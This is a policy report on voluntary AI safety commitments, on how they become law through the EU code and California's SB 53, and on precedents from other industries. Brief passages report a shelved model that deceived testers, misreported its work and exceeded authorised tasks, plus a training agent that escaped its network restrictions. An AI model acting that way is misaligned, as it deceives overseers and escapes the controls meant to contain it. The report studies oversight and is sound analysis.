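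The case for the change is that if one careful company pauses while its competitors carry on, the dangerous capability arrives anyway, and the company that paused has less influence over what happens next. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed slowing or pausing development on strict conditions. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time and on terms that others could verify. Google DeepMind's chief executive has also expressed support for a pause.

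No company has committed to pausing first, however, and the companies have not defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. If a promise lapses when competitors behave badly, every company can use the others as its excuse. Such a condition is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for competitors' conduct.

Anthropic at least explained its decision, and other companies loosened their commitments too. The index's reviewers found that OpenAI had left itself room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had backed away from its own. These four companies are among the six whose frameworks contained all the core parts of the Seoul promise at the end of 2025. The other two, G42 and Microsoft, were not in the index. Axios' *AI companies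 retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

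*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking first. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools when this could be unsafe.

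Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the problem as a trade-off. The new model was less likely to give up on a hard task, but that persistence seems to have made it more likely to push past its limits. OpenAI planned to find the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model.

This is the clearest public case of a leading developer holding back a finished model on safety grounds, and OpenAI did it without waiting for its competitors. But OpenAI may not have done it to keep a promise. According to METR, OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Lying to users and exceeding instructions are not among those three, so OpenAI seems to have applied a separate standard. It also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, because customers do not want an agent that misreports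 its work, and the company already faced a lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach.

On 3 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra, a model it did release, had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI's framework allows the release of such a model if the company's own leaders decide the safeguards are good enough.

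A week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had paused work on its most powerful models for a different reason. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the company did not end the training run until about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, testing and tool use for its most powerful models until it had further precautions in place.

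### Have the White House Accord's outside assessments begun?

There is no public evidence that AI companies have kept their promises. On 3 December 2026, the Accord's six signatories had yet to hire their auditors and agreed to do so by the end of the month, so the first real test of the Accord will come in 2027.

Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that some of the firms likely to do the audits had already met the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation by the time of the signing. The choice of auditors may be contentious, because Trump administration officials had distrusted several of the best-qualified groups over their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

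### Vague wording, cost or competition?

A company may fail to keep a promise because the wording was unclear, because keeping it was expensive, or because keeping it would help competitors. The evidence can rule out unclear wording in some cases, but it is much less useful for determining whether the reason was expense or competition.

Vague wording was clearly a problem with the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues' two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgments, largely because the text was ambiguous. Meta and Salesforce could also claim success by reading their promises generously. But the Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework by February 2025 was clear, and eight of the 20 signatories had not done so by that December. When companies retreated from pausing, they replaced fairly clear commitments with vaguer ones, so the vagueness resulted from their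 decision rather than causing it.

Cost may explain some of the pattern. The large companies in the Frontier Model Forum did better than most others, and the reviewers for the index found that no company had tested its flagship model in human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on whether a model makes people better at causing harm. These trials take time and money. But Apple, one of the world's richest companies, came last in the White House study, and Magic, a small start-up, published a framework while the much larger Mistral did not. Most companies had also not named an executive responsible for risk, which costs very little.

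The best evidence that competition leads companies to drop promises is in their frameworks, where several wrote that their requirements may depend on what competitors do. But this is only their stated reason, and competitors would be a convenient excuse for a company that wanted to drop an expensive promise for some other reason. The Astra case shows that companies do not always give in to competitive pressure, although delaying one model is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping development indefinitely.

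Legal risk may also affect how companies treat their commitments. California's SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep the promises in their frameworks, but also a reason to include fewer.

Cost and competition are hard to separate because much of the cost of a delay is the business that a company loses to competitors. One way to tell which matters more would be to see how companies respond to a rule that binds all the leading developers. The tests and safeguards would cost each company about as much as before, but nobody would gain by skipping them. If companies then accepted limits that they had refused alone, competition was probably the main obstacle.

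## How can a company promise become an international rule?

Governments can turn a company's promise into a wider rule in five main ways:

- copy its wording into a code;
- have companies report on it in a common format;
- get a standards body to turn it into a technical standard;
- write a law that relies on it;
- make it a condition of selling to the government or entering the market.

The promise that outsiders will test a model before release has followed most of these routes. Companies first made it at the White House in July 2023, and by the end of 2025 versions of it were in a Californian statute and a European code backed by law. The European version is now the most demanding. California requires developers to disclose how much they used outside testers, but does not require them to use any.

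### Copying the words into a code

Copying a company promise into an international code is quick because the wording already exists and some companies have accepted it. In July 2023 seven companies promised "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They would draw on "independent domain experts" for major public releases, but only for models more powerful than any then on the market. The Biden administration called the promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations and said it would work with allies on an international code of conduct.

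The scope changed when eight more companies joined in September. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers models more powerful than the best one "produced by the company making the commitment". This was stricter for companies behind the leaders, which under the July wording could have improved their models for years without having to test them, as long as none surpassed GPT-4.

The G7 code, published in October, clearly borrows from the White House promises. The G7 and the White House both note that hacking abilities "could also have useful defensive applications", and both tell companies to guard against insider threats as carefully as they guard their most valuable trade secrets. Their passages on weapons are also similar, though the G7 added nuclear risks and a mention of non-state actors. Inflection AI was one of the seven companies that made the White House promises,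 and its *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* describes the code as building on them so that they operate "not just in the US but globally".

Action 1 of the G7 code calls for "diverse internal and independent external testing measures". This version of the outside-testing promise is stronger than the original in three ways. "Independent" describes the testing itself, not just experts whom a company might consult. Testing should happen at "several checkpoints", and the code does not exempt models weaker than the 2023 frontier.

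But the wording was originally a promise by seven named companies, whereas in the G7 code it is a recommendation from governments that any company may ignore.

### Asking every company the same question

A common report can lead to a testing requirement even though it does not impose one. Once companies have answered the same question in public, outsiders can see which practices are normal, and a regulator can later make those practices the minimum.

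Question 1c of the OECD's Reporting Framework, on testing before release, covers outside testing. It leaves out the earlier "should", so a company that used no outside testers could say so and still complete its report. But the public gets a dated statement of what the company did.

The first answers ranged from a detailed account by OpenAI to a link from Anthropic, and were too uneven to set a minimum standard. If version 2.0 produces answers that people can compare, regulators may find them more useful than the companies expect, because European rules increasingly use the best current practice as the standard for each developer.

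### Turning a practice into a technical standard

In a standards body, experts from companies, governments and universities agree on a precise version of a practice. The White House signatories promised to adopt shared standards, including "future standards related to red-teaming". Action 10 of the Hiroshima code encourages developers to help write international standards for testing methods.

Promises to label AI-generated content have come closer to becoming international rules than promises on testing have. In 2021 Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded a coalition to write a specification for recording where an image or video came from, and later took their work to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The White House signatories promised labels in 2023. EU law has required machine-readable marks on AI-generated content since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to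 €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). More than 180 organisations have signed a separate voluntary code on how to meet that duty.

Outside testing is well behind labelling. In November 2026 the signatories of the Paris Call were still promising to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models, supported by "common technical standards" (Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026)). Part of the reason is probably technical. Software can either read a label or not, but a test of whether a model helps people make weapons depends on the tester's skill and can go out of date with the next model.

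The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says outside assessors bring independence and specialised knowledge, but describes their work as supplementing a company's own safety processes, not replacing them. The Forum's member companies know the most about testing frontier models, so a standard on outside testing would probably start close to this position.

### Backing a code with a law: the EU's Code of Practice

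The EU has gone furthest in linking a voluntary code to binding law. Its AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning the large-scale harms that come with such models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

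The Act has little detail on how to do any of this, so independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with input from companies and other groups. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the most advanced models.

Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the code, which means less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

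Signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives a company a presumption of conformity, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This would mean that regulators assume a signatory complies until they find otherwise. But the code itself states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Under the Act, the full presumption comes only with European technical standards, and companies may rely on the code until those standards exist.

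The safety chapter works roughly like this:

1. The developer writes a safety framework and gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy.
2. It identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale hacking; and harmful manipulation.
3. It analyses each risk, partly by testing the model.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again.
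5. It reports to the AI Office on what it did.

The developer must go through the whole process at least once before putting the model on the EU market.

Much of this comes from the promises companies made at Seoul in 2024, but a public body now reads the framework. Developers must also explain every change to it in a changelog and, at least once a year, list any occasions when they did not follow it. Such an explanation would have been useful in August 2025, when xAI removed capability thresholds from its framework without a clear justification. xAI has signed this chapter, so it should now have to explain such a change to the AI Office.

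Developers have to justify their criteria for acceptable risk, but each still writes its own, which is the biggest weakness of the Seoul promises.

### What the EU code did to the outside-testing promise

The first draft of the code called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for instance by the AI Office and other outside evaluators, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. In the final version, "independent external evaluators" must test the model unless one of two exceptions applies.

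The first exception covers a model that is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. To qualify, it must not outscore the earlier model on relevant benchmarks by more than a negligible margin. A new model that advances the frontier could hardly meet this condition, so the exception does little to weaken outside testing where it matters most. But it has an odd gap, because any model already on the market before July 2025 can serve as the point of comparison, even if no outsider ever tested it, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think it unsafe.

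The other exception, which is more worrying, lets a developer go ahead without outside testers if it looked for qualified ones early enough and failed to appoint any. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. Few groups can test whether a frontier model would help someone make biological weapons, and a developer could put some of them off by offering poor terms. It would then have to allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risks, but it would make that judgement itself.

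The final text also settles much that the White House and the G7 left open:

- Testers should have enough time, and 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- Where appropriate, they should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which gives a better idea of what it can do.
- They need expertise in the risk in question, such as a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field.
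- The developer may not store or analyse the testers' inputs and results without their permission.

These details are probably worth more than the first draft's unqualified wording, since a company could have met a duty to arrange "sufficient" testing by giving testers two days of access to a heavily restricted model.

Outside testers still cannot stop a release. The code also does not require their involvement during training, when it allows lighter tests that need not meet the same standards.

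People already use the European text to judge companies that never accepted it. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the text's provisions on outside testing with the practices of eight developers, including Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. CSET suggested in 2025 that the safety chapter might shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide, and such comparisons are one small way that could happen.

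### Who signed, and what the EU has done since August 2026

The Commission's list had 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Nvidia and Apple are not on the list of signatories, though a company's absence doesn't necessarily mean it has publicly refused to sign.

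Mistral had still not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. If it develops a model with systemic risk, the EU code commits it to giving the AI Office a framework. A company that missed a voluntary deadline may respond more to a regulator, although the public may not see much of what it submits.

The AI Office got its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order corrections. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026), the Office can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that breaks the code is penalised only if it has also broken the Act.

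The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The Commission has not named the recipients, but the commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks.

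A regulator now asks companies about a promise that nobody was responsible for checking in 2023. Companies that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risk fines, and the AI Office can follow up with its own evaluation of the model.

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, thinks the requests suggest that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If so, the code is becoming a standard for all companies, and Meta gained less by refusing to sign than it might have hoped.

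Limited capacity seriously constrains the AI Office. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. That may be enough to read frameworks and ask good questions, but probably not to test every frontier model thoroughly. The AI Office will depend on outside evaluators for much of what it knows, so the exception for developers that cannot find an outside evaluator matters more.

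### Making companies follow their own frameworks: SB 53

California took a different approach with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

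Under SB 53, a developer's framework must explain how it uses outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose the extent of their involvement. A company that used no outside evaluators can probably comply by saying so.

The promise therefore gained legal force but lost most of its content. A company can restore some of that content by making a firm commitment to outside testing in its framework, because breaking that commitment could then lead to a fine. But if the framework says only that the company "may" use outside testers, the state has very little to enforce.

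California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which has no such requirement, passed a year later. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which also relies on developers' own published frameworks.

Developers now have to write one framework that satisfies several authorities, which is making the frameworks more alike. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template written for an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the EU code and secondarily on SB 53 and METR's own comparison of companies' frameworks, and it includes a part on independent external assessors. A company in Canada or South Korea that started from this template would adopt European and Californian expectations without any treaty between governments.

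| Text | Wording on outside testing | When it applies | If a company does no outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | "external red-teaming" | Major releases above the 2023 frontier | Criticism |
| White House, September 2023 | Much the same | Models better than the company's own best | Criticism |
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | "independent external testing measures" | Several points, particularly before release | Criticism, mainly if the company endorsed the code |
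| Reporting Framework, February 2025 | A question about testing | When the company reports | It can write that it did none |
| EU code, July 2025 | "independent external evaluators" | Before a systemic-risk model enters the EU market, with two exceptions | Questions from the AI Office; a fine if it broke the Act |
| SB 53, September 2025 | A duty to disclose outsiders' role | At release | No penalty, provided it discloses this and its framework promised nothing more |

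### Making a promise the price of a sale

Governments can also require a promise from companies that want to sell to them, often without a new law, because a buyer can set its own terms. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that met two "unbiased AI principles", on accuracy and political neutrality. A government could require outside testing in the same way. The condition would apply only to companies that want the contract, but most large developers sell to governments.

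President Emmanuel Macron of France has made a much broader proposal, that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call to get access to markets. He argued for this in a video message to a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026, dpa-AFX reported. By Macron's count, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call by then. Google and Meta did not sign at the launch on 9 November, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Macron's condition would put pressure on companies like these.

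If companies only have to agree to the principles, the proposal is less demanding than it sounds. Developers that sign the Paris Call promise, among other things, to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models (ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026)). Google already has a more specific obligation to the EU under the Code of Practice. A condition would change companies' behaviour only if governments checked what they did after signing, which would make it very close to a licensing system.

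France also could not easily do this alone. The AI Act sets common rules for the EU market, and member states generally cannot add their own barriers to AI products. Macron would have to persuade the EU to change its rules, or limit the condition to what the French government buys. Countries outside the EU have more freedom, but most have less leverage. If Bahrain closed its market to a developer that refused to sign, the developer would lose few customers, and Bahrain would lose an AI supplier. A large group of countries acting together would have a much better chance.

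Unlike the other routes, a market condition can reach foreign developers. But a company can still stay away. In 2024 Meta withheld some models from Europe because of uncertainty about Europe's rules. A model that never enters the market can still cause harm there, for example if criminals elsewhere use it to attack European hospitals.

### Do voluntary rules prepare the way for binding ones, or delay them?

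Supporters of voluntary rules argue that they let governments and companies learn what works before anyone writes a law, while critics argue that the rules give governments an excuse not to write one. Both claims are hard to test because nobody can observe what legislators would have done if companies had promised nothing.

The history of outside testing supports the first claim to some extent. The White House signatories intended their promises to last until regulation covered the same issues. Both the EU code and SB 53 rely on safety frameworks, which companies were writing before any law required them. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) calls the EU code the first major effort to put high-level ideas about AI safety into practice. The experts who drafted the code could work from existing company documents.

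The AI Act also suggests that it helps to work out the details before a law takes effect. A voluntary code was ready for the EU's rules on general-purpose models, and enforcement began on schedule. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and in some cases August 2028, in large part because technical standards were late. Industry lobbying and wider worries about Europe's competitiveness also contributed to the delay.

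Company promises supplied content for the EU's AI Act, but they did not lead the EU to legislate. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, two years before the White House meeting. Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe a general movement from soft law towards binding rules, but that sequence does not show that soft law caused the binding rules.

The best evidence that voluntary promises delay binding rules comes from Washington. Three years after the "first step" promises of 2023, AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and the federal government's most prominent response was another set of voluntary promises. But the Trump administration's dislike of regulation would be enough to explain this, and the 2023 promises did not stop California or New York from legislating.

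Voluntary rules may have more influence on what a law contains than on when it passes. In California, a proposal for mandatory outside audits failed to become law, while a requirement to publish the kind of framework that leading companies already had was enacted. A law is much easier to pass if it requires what companies already do, but it may then require no more than that. The EU code is a partial exception, because its provisions on outside testing go beyond what most companies had promised. This may be because Europe had already passed the AI Act, so companies could no longer avoid a law and were negotiating over how to comply.

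Business groups' support for common rules is consistent with both claims. In October 2026, Japanese and American business leaders urged their governments to base AI risk management on the Hiroshima process, to avoid "a fragmented playing field that stifles industry-led innovation" (Jiji Press' *Japanese, U.S. Biz Leaders Call for AI Governance Cooperation*). They may want one set of rules instead of many, or voluntary rules instead of binding ones, and quite possibly both.

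The White House Accord will provide a better test in 2027. By then, its signatories should have hired outside auditors and adopted minimum standards, which would give Congress an established practice to write into law. If the audits go well and the administration cites them as proof that no law is needed, the critics will have a strong case.

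## How have voluntary international codes worked in other fields?

Voluntary codes in other fields have had very different results. A code on pesticides led to a treaty, and a code for private security companies became a condition of some contracts. Most states joined a missile code, but China did not, and a code for outer space failed before formal negotiations began. The chemical industry's code is especially useful as evidence because US law required companies to report their pollution, so researchers could measure whether members did better than other firms.

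### Pesticides: a voluntary procedure that became a treaty

In the early 1980s, companies were exporting pesticides to many countries that had no system for assessing them. Some of these products were illegal or tightly restricted in the countries where they were made. In response, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) spent three years developing the *International Code of Conduct on the Distribution and Use of Pesticides*, which its member states adopted on 28 November 1985. The code covers testing, labelling, advertising and sale, and was meant mainly for countries without adequate pesticide laws.

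The final text left out "prior informed consent", under which exporters may send a listed pesticide to a country only if its government has agreed to accept it. A majority of members expressed "deep concern" that this had been dropped from the draft, but they adopted the code anyway to avoid delay. In its place, the code called only for a government that banned or severely restricted a pesticide to notify other countries, and to alert an importing country around the time of the first shipment.

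In 1987 members decided that the code should require consent, and on 29 November 1989 they amended it to do so, according to FAO. Many of them already doubted that a voluntary procedure would be enough. The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio called for a binding procedure by 2000, and governments negotiated it between March 1996 and March 1998. The treaty opened for signature in September 1998 and took effect on 24 February 2004, according to the Rotterdam Convention's official history. The whole process took a little over 18 years.

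The voluntary stage seems to have made the treaty easier to negotiate. A paper for the Rotterdam Convention negotiators reported that governments, leading chemical industry associations and campaign groups all supported the existing voluntary procedure. Officials had been running it for years, and the treaty mostly made it compulsory.

*Information in International Environmental Governance* (Krueger, 2000) found that the binding version made information exchange clearer and more transparent, and was most useful to countries that could not have obtained the information themselves. Krueger measured things like how often governments sent and answered notifications, so the study does not show whether fewer people were poisoned.

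The treaty has limits. The United States signed it but has not ratified it. The parties must also agree before a chemical can be added to the list. IISD reported that in 2025 they could not agree to add chlorpyrifos, a pesticide that governments had decided days earlier to eliminate under a different treaty.

### Private security: clients who insist on membership

Private security companies guard embassies, convoys and aid workers, often in places where the local courts barely function. The Swiss foreign ministry drew up a code for them with members of the industry and two Geneva research centres, according to Geneva Academy's *The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers*. They finished it in 2010.

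Three years later, an association was set up to certify companies under the code, monitor them afterwards and develop a complaints procedure (DCAF's *Private security regulation*). Its members are governments, companies and civil society groups. The current text, ICoCA's *International Code of Conduct* (2024), provides for audits, monitoring of companies' work in the field and a way of dealing with alleged violations. Three years after its publication, the Hiroshima code has none of these.

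Companies can still decline to join, but their clients give them a reason to accept the checks. Buzatu's *Towards an International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers* describes a trend of governments and other clients writing compliance into their contracts. The US State Department, for example, made membership a condition of its main contract for guarding diplomats. In Iraq, where many companies had joined, a growing number of clients required membership, according to ICoCA's *Case for Support* (2022). ICoCA wrote that document to raise funds, so it had reason to stress success, but the document also says that the local groups that watch for violations needed much more support.

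The leverage stops where clients don't care. Russia's Wagner Group fought for governments that set no such condition, and it never joined.

### Missiles: many subscribers, but not China

The Hague Code of Conduct took effect on 25 November 2002 with 93 subscribing states, according to the US State Department's *Hague Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation*. It grew out of talks within the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinate limits on missile exports, according to Brockmann and Héau's *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation*.

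Subscribers to the Hague Code of Conduct promise "maximum possible restraint" in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. They make a yearly declaration about their missiles and policies (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The HCoC and Northeast Asian States* (2022)). They are also supposed to notify one another before launches. The code creates no legal obligations and has no inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *International Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation*.

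Membership of the Hague Code of Conduct grew steadily. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Welcome Package* (2024) counted 144 subscribers in March 2024, though *The Hague Code of Conduct and China* (2024) gave the number as 143 that October. Subscribers include the United States, Russia, France, India and Japan, but not China, Iran, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan, which all have ballistic missiles.

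The total is therefore a poor measure of success. A state that has no missiles and doesn't want any gives up nothing by promising restraint. Even the two largest missile powers, the United States and Russia, were slow to do what they had promised. In 2009, Gormley found that they were not meeting the code's "modest requirements", particularly on launch notices. It is also hard to accuse a state of breaking the main promise, because the code has no measure of how much restraint is possible.

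### Outer space: a dispute over who may negotiate

The European Union proposed a code for activities in space in September 2007 and had a first draft by December 2008. The aim was to prevent collisions and reduce debris, which can destroy any country's satellites. The EU held three rounds of open consultations in 2013 and 2014, in Kyiv, Bangkok and Luxembourg.

Many governments nevertheless saw the draft as a European text they were being asked to approve. In July 2014 the leaders of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa called for negotiations inside the UN, by consensus and "without specific deadlines". The United States and EU members had resisted UN negotiations because they feared getting stuck in procedure, according to Arms Control Today's *EU Ready for Negotiations on Space Code*.

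Delegates from 109 states met in New York on 27 July 2015 for what the EU had billed as multilateral negotiations. They changed the agenda at the start of the week and negotiated nothing. The chair's summary, Marchisio's *Multilateral Negotiations on an International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities* (2015), records that many participants thought only the UN could authorise negotiations. They also disagreed about where in the UN these should take place:

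- The Conference on Disarmament had limited membership and had been deadlocked for years.
- The Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space had the technical experts, but it also had limited membership and dealt only with civil uses.
- The General Assembly included everyone and had the most support.

States also disagreed about the code's content. The draft reaffirmed their right to self-defence. Farnsworth's *No End in Sight for Space Code* reports that critics thought this clause could lead to weapons in space, and that China, Russia and some non-aligned states wanted the code to cover only peaceful uses. The United States and many others wanted it to forbid deliberately creating debris, including with anti-satellite weapons.

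Observers disagreed about whether the procedural complaint was sincere. Arms Control Wonk's *Space Code of Conduct Mugged in New York* (2015) blamed Russia and China for organising the opposition. But the EU had worked on the text for eight years without a mandate those countries accepted, so opponents could easily avoid discussing its content. Arms Control Today's *Space Code Process Called ‘Unsuccessful’* (2016) reported that Mallory Stewart, a US official, called the process "unsuccessful" in January 2016 and said that countries had not agreed on what counted as a space weapon or a peaceful use.

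A narrower effort did better. In 2019 the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which includes China and Russia, adopted 21 voluntary guidelines for keeping space usable in the long term.

### Chemicals: did Responsible Care reduce pollution?

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Similar programmes run in many other countries, but most of the evidence on how well they work comes from the United States.

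Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have procedures and staff for reducing pollution, but each company decided how much to reduce it. Companies assessed themselves every year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company, but it had never done so for failing to follow the codes.

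King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked, using data on 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Their method had four main steps:

1. They added up each plant's yearly emissions of 246 toxic chemicals, giving more weight to the more dangerous ones. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated the emissions E\* to expect from a plant of size s, with the formula E\* = α + β₁s + β₂s².
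3. They subtracted expected from actual emissions, E − E\*. A positive result meant that the plant was dirtier than others of its size and type.
4. They combined the results for each firm's plants and compared how fast members and non-members improved from year to year.

The firms that joined tended to be large, well known, focused on chemicals and dirtier than similar firms. After joining, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and fell faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme.

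The finding that members did worse is less certain than the finding that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant. That test has little statistical power, because it relies only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

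Later research found that, between 1988 and 2001, plants owned by members released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by other firms.

The main evidence in the programme's favour comes from accident data. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by 69%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. A different statistical method also showed a reduction, but of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

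One plausible explanation for the difference is that accidents hurt the company itself. An explosion destroys equipment, stops production and attracts news coverage, while a firm can release a permitted chemical for years with little harm to itself. If so, a code without penalties can still help companies do what is already in their interest.

King and Lenox concluded that programmes like this probably need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that the industry had introduced outside verification and a system for disciplining members, and that early research suggested these were helping.

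The evidence since then is discouraging. Outside certification became compulsory for members in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) also found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Accidents may already have fallen so far that certification had less room to reduce them, but that cannot explain the result for pollution.

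### What separated the codes that gained force?

| Code | Who joined | Who checks | What a violator could lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides, 1985 | FAO member states | Governments | After 1989, access to a country that refuses the product | Treaty in force since 2004 |
| Missiles, 2002 | About 144 states, without China | Nobody; states make declarations | Nothing specified | Wide membership, patchy compliance |
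| Private security, 2010 | Companies, governments, civil society groups | The code's association | Membership, and contracts that require it | Force where clients insist |
| Outer space, proposed 2007 | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing | No agreed text |
| Responsible Care, US, 1989 | About 160 chemical companies by 1996 | The company; outside certifiers from 2005 | Membership, in theory | Fewer accidents, no clear gain on pollution |

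Five cases are too few to prove which factor mattered most, and the successes had several advantages at once. But some of the differences are large enough to be useful for AI.

Pesticide importers could turn away a shipment and security clients could hire another firm, but nobody had similar power under the missile code. Governments could also turn away AI developers that break a code. This would be harder because a government that rejects a leading developer may have to accept a weaker model, whereas security clients have many other companies to choose from.

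**The pesticide and security codes did not need every rival to join.** A country can protect its farmers from a pesticide even if its neighbour imports it, and a client in Iraq can insist on certified guards whatever Wagner does. Missile restraint is different, because a state that limits its missiles is at a disadvantage if its rival keeps building them. AI involves both kinds of problem. A government can require testing before a model goes on sale in its country, with or without China's agreement. A limit on how fast companies develop AI is much more like a limit on missiles, and such a code would probably not last long if either the United States or China stayed out.

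This is also a reason to be careful with membership totals. Most members of the Hiroshima process's Friends Group, for example, have no frontier developer whose behaviour they could change.

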